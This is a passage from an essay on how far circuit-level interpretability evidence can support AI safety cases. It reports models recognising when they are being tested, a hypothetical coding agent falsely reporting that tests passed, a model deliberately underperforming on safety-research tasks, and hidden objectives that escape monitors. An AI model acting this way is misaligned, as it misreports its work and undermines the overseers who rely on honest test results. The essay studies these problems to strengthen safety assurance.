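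The clustering algorithm of Rai and colleagues can also suggest candidate modifiers. In GPT-2, it separated name-completion prompts with two people from those with three people and those with letters in place of names. But in Llama, it grouped prompts about the first object in a list with prompts about the eighth, even though that difference mattered a lot in Qwen. Clustering can't show that a list of modifiers is complete, and it covers only prompts that someone has already collected.

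The effects within each class are also uncertain. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that estimates of a component's causal importance vary widely even between inputs from one distribution, so a figure such as 30% for long prompts should have its own error range before it goes into the formula.

One response is to rely less on explanations and more on tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that researchers should measure progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete problems in current models that stand in for the eventual goal. The team no longer aims for a near-complete account of a network, partly because of self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for an ablation and obscure its effect.

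Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a steering direction for this awareness. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Their understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete.

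Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds beyond the task. Both sides cite the finding that probes built on sparse autoencoders did not generalise as well as researchers had hoped. Google DeepMind takes this as a reason to test methods on tasks early, while Joshi and colleagues argue that the training data was not varied enough to determine which features would generalise.

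The pragmatists are right that a useful intervention doesn't require a complete list of effect modifiers. But the Sonnet result needed little transport, since the researchers applied the steering direction to the same model they wanted to test. The team's larger aim is to find methods that will work on future models, which again raises the question of whether findings carry over. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that findings in tiny models such as GPT-2 small may be quirks that don't generalise, and advises researchers to check what happens on a different distribution. Such a test provides evidence from the target setting, or from one closer to it, which the formal theory also requires when nobody can justify the assumptions. Under that theory, researchers should choose a distribution that varies the properties most likely to change the effect, and should apply the result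 only to the classes of input they tested.

Evidence also suggests that causal knowledge helps before anyone has a full list of modifiers. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct on tasks such as manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the model has computed the key intermediate values, and another makes its prediction from those values. On inputs unlike the original data, both did better than methods whose features had no established causal role. This supports choosing causal features over merely predictive ones, but coverage is still necessary because a method can do better on the new inputs that researchers tried and still fail on a kind they left out.

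## What circuit evidence can support in a safety case

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs reasons to think it is safe enough, and anyone reviewing the decision needs to be able to check them. The nuclear and aviation industries set out such reasons in a safety case, and since 2024 AI companies and governments have been adapting the idea. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

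- The objectives define "safe enough". In one of their examples, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million.
- The arguments break the objectives down into smaller claims that together imply them.
- The evidence supports those claims, for example with test results and reports from outside red teams (people who try to make the system fail).
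- The scope covers the model, its users, its safeguards and any other conditions under which the argument holds.

Usually the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Everyone starts by assuming the system is unsafe. If the case relies on a circuit, its scope also has to include the checkpoint, the prompts, the ablation and the metric, because changing any of these can change the result.

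Buhl and colleagues' example allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for further training with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Beyond those limits, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at release. They note that engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not only because it passes tests. They want a safety case to cover a system from the start of development until its retirement. For circuits, this would help because a developer who had followed one through training would know how quickly its heads change roles and how soon a finding about it might go out of date.

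### Where model internals come in

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two possible uses of interpretability in a safety case. A developer could use it to help remove misalignment or to detect misalignment. For detection, the developer also needs separate evidence that the detector is accurate.

Roger Grosse sketched a case of the first kind on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024). ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could cause catastrophic harm. In the sketch, developers use sparse autoencoders to find features linked to deception or harmful plans, then monitor them in deployment. If the most worrying features activate more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. To validate the method, one team builds deliberately misaligned models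 and another tries to detect them. Grosse says none of the sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

The sketch relies on features, but a version based on circuits would follow similar logic and have the same main difficulty. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that a feature for harmful intent should almost never activate in ordinary use, so researchers have to find it elsewhere, such as in the base model, in transcripts of harmful behaviour from another source, or in a model they have prompted or steered to behave badly. In each case they have to hope the feature carries over to deployment. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers could show that this is likely but would struggle to become highly confident.

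A LessWrong commenter on the sketch noted that it tests the monitoring on only three misaligned models, and guessed that the monitoring could still have a one-in-three chance of failing completely in deployment. That figure is an intuition, but a method that failed on half of all such models would still pass three independent tests one time in eight.

Anthropic has since used evidence from internals in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models:

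- For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers compared internal representations during training. Their experiment on the model's awareness of being tested used staged scenarios that tempt it to misbehave and longer simulated audits.
- In the tests for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to a particular output on one prompt. Of the methods in these cards, this is the closest to circuit analysis.
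- For Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), an automated system monitored features for deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card, it ran on transcripts sampled periodically during post-training. The evidence therefore comes from a series of unfinished checkpoints working on training tasks.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used a tool that describes activations in words. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of that summary, explains that researchers built the tool from an earlier version of the model and that its descriptions may contain made-up details. Even reading the evidence therefore meant applying a tool built from one model version to another.

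This circuit evidence comes from training and staged tests, so it can support a claim about what the released model does for users only if the findings carry over to that model in real use.

Anthropic also writes risk reports, which are closer to full safety cases, and released the first as a pilot in October 2025. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) makes a series of numbered claims. The first three cover what to expect based on earlier models and training incentives, what the alignment tests found, and whether the model could have undermined those tests. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed an unredacted version.

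The scope of such claims is easy to overstate. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red team had tested only one key component of the monitoring system.

### A sample argument

Suppose a coding agent sometimes reports that a program passed its tests when it failed them. Researchers study checkpoint A on a set of test tasks, where 20% of its reports are false. Ablating circuit C reduces this to 1%. The developer trains the model further, finds that C is hardly ever active in the new checkpoint B, and wants to release B. The argument that B won't give users false reports needs six steps:

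| Step | Type of inference | A similar step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. C drives false reports in checkpoint A on the test tasks | Causal test, no transfer | GPT-2's name circuit scored differently under different ablations |
| 2. C also drives them on users' tasks | Transfer to new prompts | Qwen's first-object circuit scored 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object |
| 3. C still has this role in checkpoint B | Transfer to new weights | Head 4.6 in Pythia-160M stopped being a name mover |
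| 4. The measure of C's activity still works in B and on users' tasks | Transfer to new prompts and weights | A probe for Gemini missed 99% of long harmful requests |
| 5. C is inactive in a sample of B's work and will stay inactive in deployment | Transfer from a sample to future requests | Training against misleading cues often failed when the cue came last |
| 6. No other circuit in B produces false reports | Completeness | GPT-2's backup name movers took over after an ablation |

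Researchers can test steps 2 to 4 directly if they have checkpoint B and a sample of users' tasks. They would ablate C again and check whether its measured activity still predicts false reports. But if B gives almost no false reports in the sample, an ablation has almost nothing to remove, so the test can't show whether C would still cause them.

Step 6 is different because it concerns circuits that nobody has found. Even if C carried over perfectly, that wouldn't be evidence that C is the only route to a false report. In this example, 1% of reports were still false when C was ablated, which is a reason to suspect another route. Further training could also have reduced C's activity while leaving another route intact, especially if that route rarely produced false reports that the developer could detect. Grosse's sketch depends on a similar step, that the model can't carry out serious sabotage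 without triggering the monitored features.

Researchers can try to disprove step 6 by ablating C in checkpoint B and looking for prompts that still produce false reports. One clear case refutes the step, but if they find none, the strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the search was. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues avoided this problem for small networks trained on group operations by proving minimum accuracies over all possible inputs. But a network that combines rearrangements of five objects has only 14,400 possible inputs, far fewer than a language model has.

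An argument with this many steps needs high confidence in each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-component part of a safety case about cyberattacks. Being 95% confident in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in every component, because 0.993<sup>7</sup> is about 0.95. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the six steps here and treats them as independent, their confidence in the whole argument is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%. The steps probably aren't independent, since an unfamiliar kind of task could undermine several at once. That could make 53% too low, but confidence in the whole argument can't exceed 90%.

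Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach. Here, the developer could have a program compare each of the agent's reports with the test log. This check would catch a false report whichever circuit produced it, so it doesn't depend on step 6.

### What a sample of 1,282 prompts shows

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many prompts are needed to put a limit on a circuit's errors. Here an error is the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. The 95th percentile is the value that the error stays at or below on 95% of prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso find an upper bound on it as follows:

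1. Draw 1,282 prompts independently from the same distribution and measure the circuit's error on each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 1,231st error, which is 96% of the way up the list. The extra percentage point is a safety margin, or slack, of ε = 0.01.

With 95% confidence, this value is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. It is too low only if at least 1,231 of the sampled errors happen to be below the true 95th percentile. On average about 1,218 would be, and the chance of getting 1,231 or more is about 5%. For *n* draws and a percentile *p* (0.95 here), the confidence is

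*F*(⌈(*p* + ε)*n*⌉ − 1; *n*, *p*),

where *F*(*k*; *n*, *p*) is the probability of at most *k* successes in *n* independent trials that each succeed with probability *p*. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

With a slack of 0.04, 59 prompts are enough. The bound is then the largest of the 59 errors. It is too low only if all 59 are below the true 95th percentile, which has a probability of 0.95<sup>59</sup>, just under 5%. However, this bound is usually further above the true percentile.

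The calculation works for any distribution of errors, but it requires independent draws. Because the million pairs in their main test reuse the same prompts, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso counted them as only 1,000 draws, which gives 92% confidence for the same percentile and slack. A thousand requests from a few long conversations would have a similar problem.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the prompts came from. The name-completion dataset has eight objects, so drawing more prompts from it cannot show how the circuit handles a ninth. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ask, for example, what would happen if Mary had secret plans to give someone an atomic bomb.

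Even on the right distribution, the bound doesn't limit how large the errors are on the remaining 5% of prompts, or 50,000 out of a million requests. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a slack of 0.0005 takes 31,236 draws and still leaves 1,000 requests per million uncovered. If a dangerous kind of prompt makes up one in 100,000 requests, the chance of including one is 1.3% with a sample of 1,282 and 27% with a sample of 31,236.

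Sampling has the same limitation for step 5 of the sample argument. If C is inactive on all 1,282 sampled tasks, it could still be active on up to 0.23% of tasks at 95% confidence.

Attackers make this worse because they don't choose prompts at random. They try many, keep the ones that work and may share them, so a prompt that was almost certain to be missing from the sample can become common. Protecting against an attacker requires a limit on the worst error on any prompt the attacker can find, and a percentile doesn't provide one. Training can expose weak points in a similar way. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. If developers edit the reward model to reflect human values better, training may lead the other model to cases where the edit doesn't work.

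### Behavioural and mechanistic evidence

Although circuit evidence has many gaps, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that testing only what a model does isn't enough either. Governments increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape human control. But a model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same outputs as one without it.

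Seth and Sankarapu consider mechanistic evidence necessary for claims that a model is free of deception or hidden objectives. They accept behavioural tests for many other claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability. They want developers to give outside evaluators enough access to use linear probes and activation patching and to compare models before and after training.

Recent evaluations support their criticism of behavioural tests. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of limited use because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report and concluded that Claude Opus 4 could in theory do significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the evaluations revealing it, though METR considered this unlikely. *Section 4a* of the online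 summary reports that Mythos Preview's internal representations of concealment and rule-breaking were regularly active during misbehaviour, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them.

The evidence that internal methods can fill the gap is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu cite a contest in which teams with interpretability tools and access to the data did much better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team with neither. Because the teams differed in both respects, the contest doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

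They also cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such probes would be less useful if deception were rare. Suppose 100 out of a million responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 of them would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. This assumes the probe works as well in deployment as in testing, and the Gemini probes often did not.

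Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if independent researchers can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from what was observed to what is claimed. Mechanistic evidence can also be fragile by this definition. For example, a circuit's inactivity doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent, and outside evaluators often can't reproduce the check because they rarely have the weights. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap on its own. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

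The value of circuit evidence depends on how a model hides its behaviour. If the model behaves well because it recognises a test, that recognition has to happen somewhere in its activations during the test, where researchers may be able to find and suppress it. This is why the Sonnet 4.5 experiment was informative. But if a rare phrase triggers the behaviour, the activations may look normal on every prompt without the phrase, and examining them would then reveal no more than reading the model's answers. Researchers would have to find the phrase or detect the mechanism from the weights.

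### Usable claims and reasons to retest

Circuit evidence can disprove a claim of safety more easily than it can establish one, because a single counterexample can be enough to disprove it. If suppressing a model's awareness of being tested makes it misbehave more, the original test results may understate how much it would misbehave in deployment.

With a suitable experiment, circuit evidence can also support these narrower claims:

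- In a given checkpoint and on given prompts, ablating the circuit reduces the behaviour by a measured amount.
- With 95% confidence, the circuit's error stays below a stated value on at least 95% of prompts from the sampled distribution.
- Part of the difference between two checkpoints passes through particular components, as with the attention patterns that made Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 more susceptible to misleading cues.

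Each of these can support one step of a safety case, but none shows that a behaviour is absent. A developer who relies on them should repeat the tests after any of the following events:

- Any further training. Buhl and colleagues' allowance of about a tenth of the pretraining compute may suit forecasts of capability, but it is far too generous for circuits. About 200 ordinary assistant examples were enough to make a base Llama model follow misleading cues in chat format. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and that the gap grew during reinforcement learning.
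- A change in the prompt format, the system message or the available tools. Before that training, the same Llama model followed misleading cues in plain text but not in chat format.
- A change in what users ask for. If only the mix of known kinds of request has changed, the transport formula may be enough to update the estimate. New kinds of request need new tests.
- Training that uses the circuit's activity as a target. The model might learn to keep the measured activity low without giving up the behaviour. Grosse's sketch rules out training on the features that the safety case relies on.
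- A new jailbreak, or an incident that the safety case did not predict. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.
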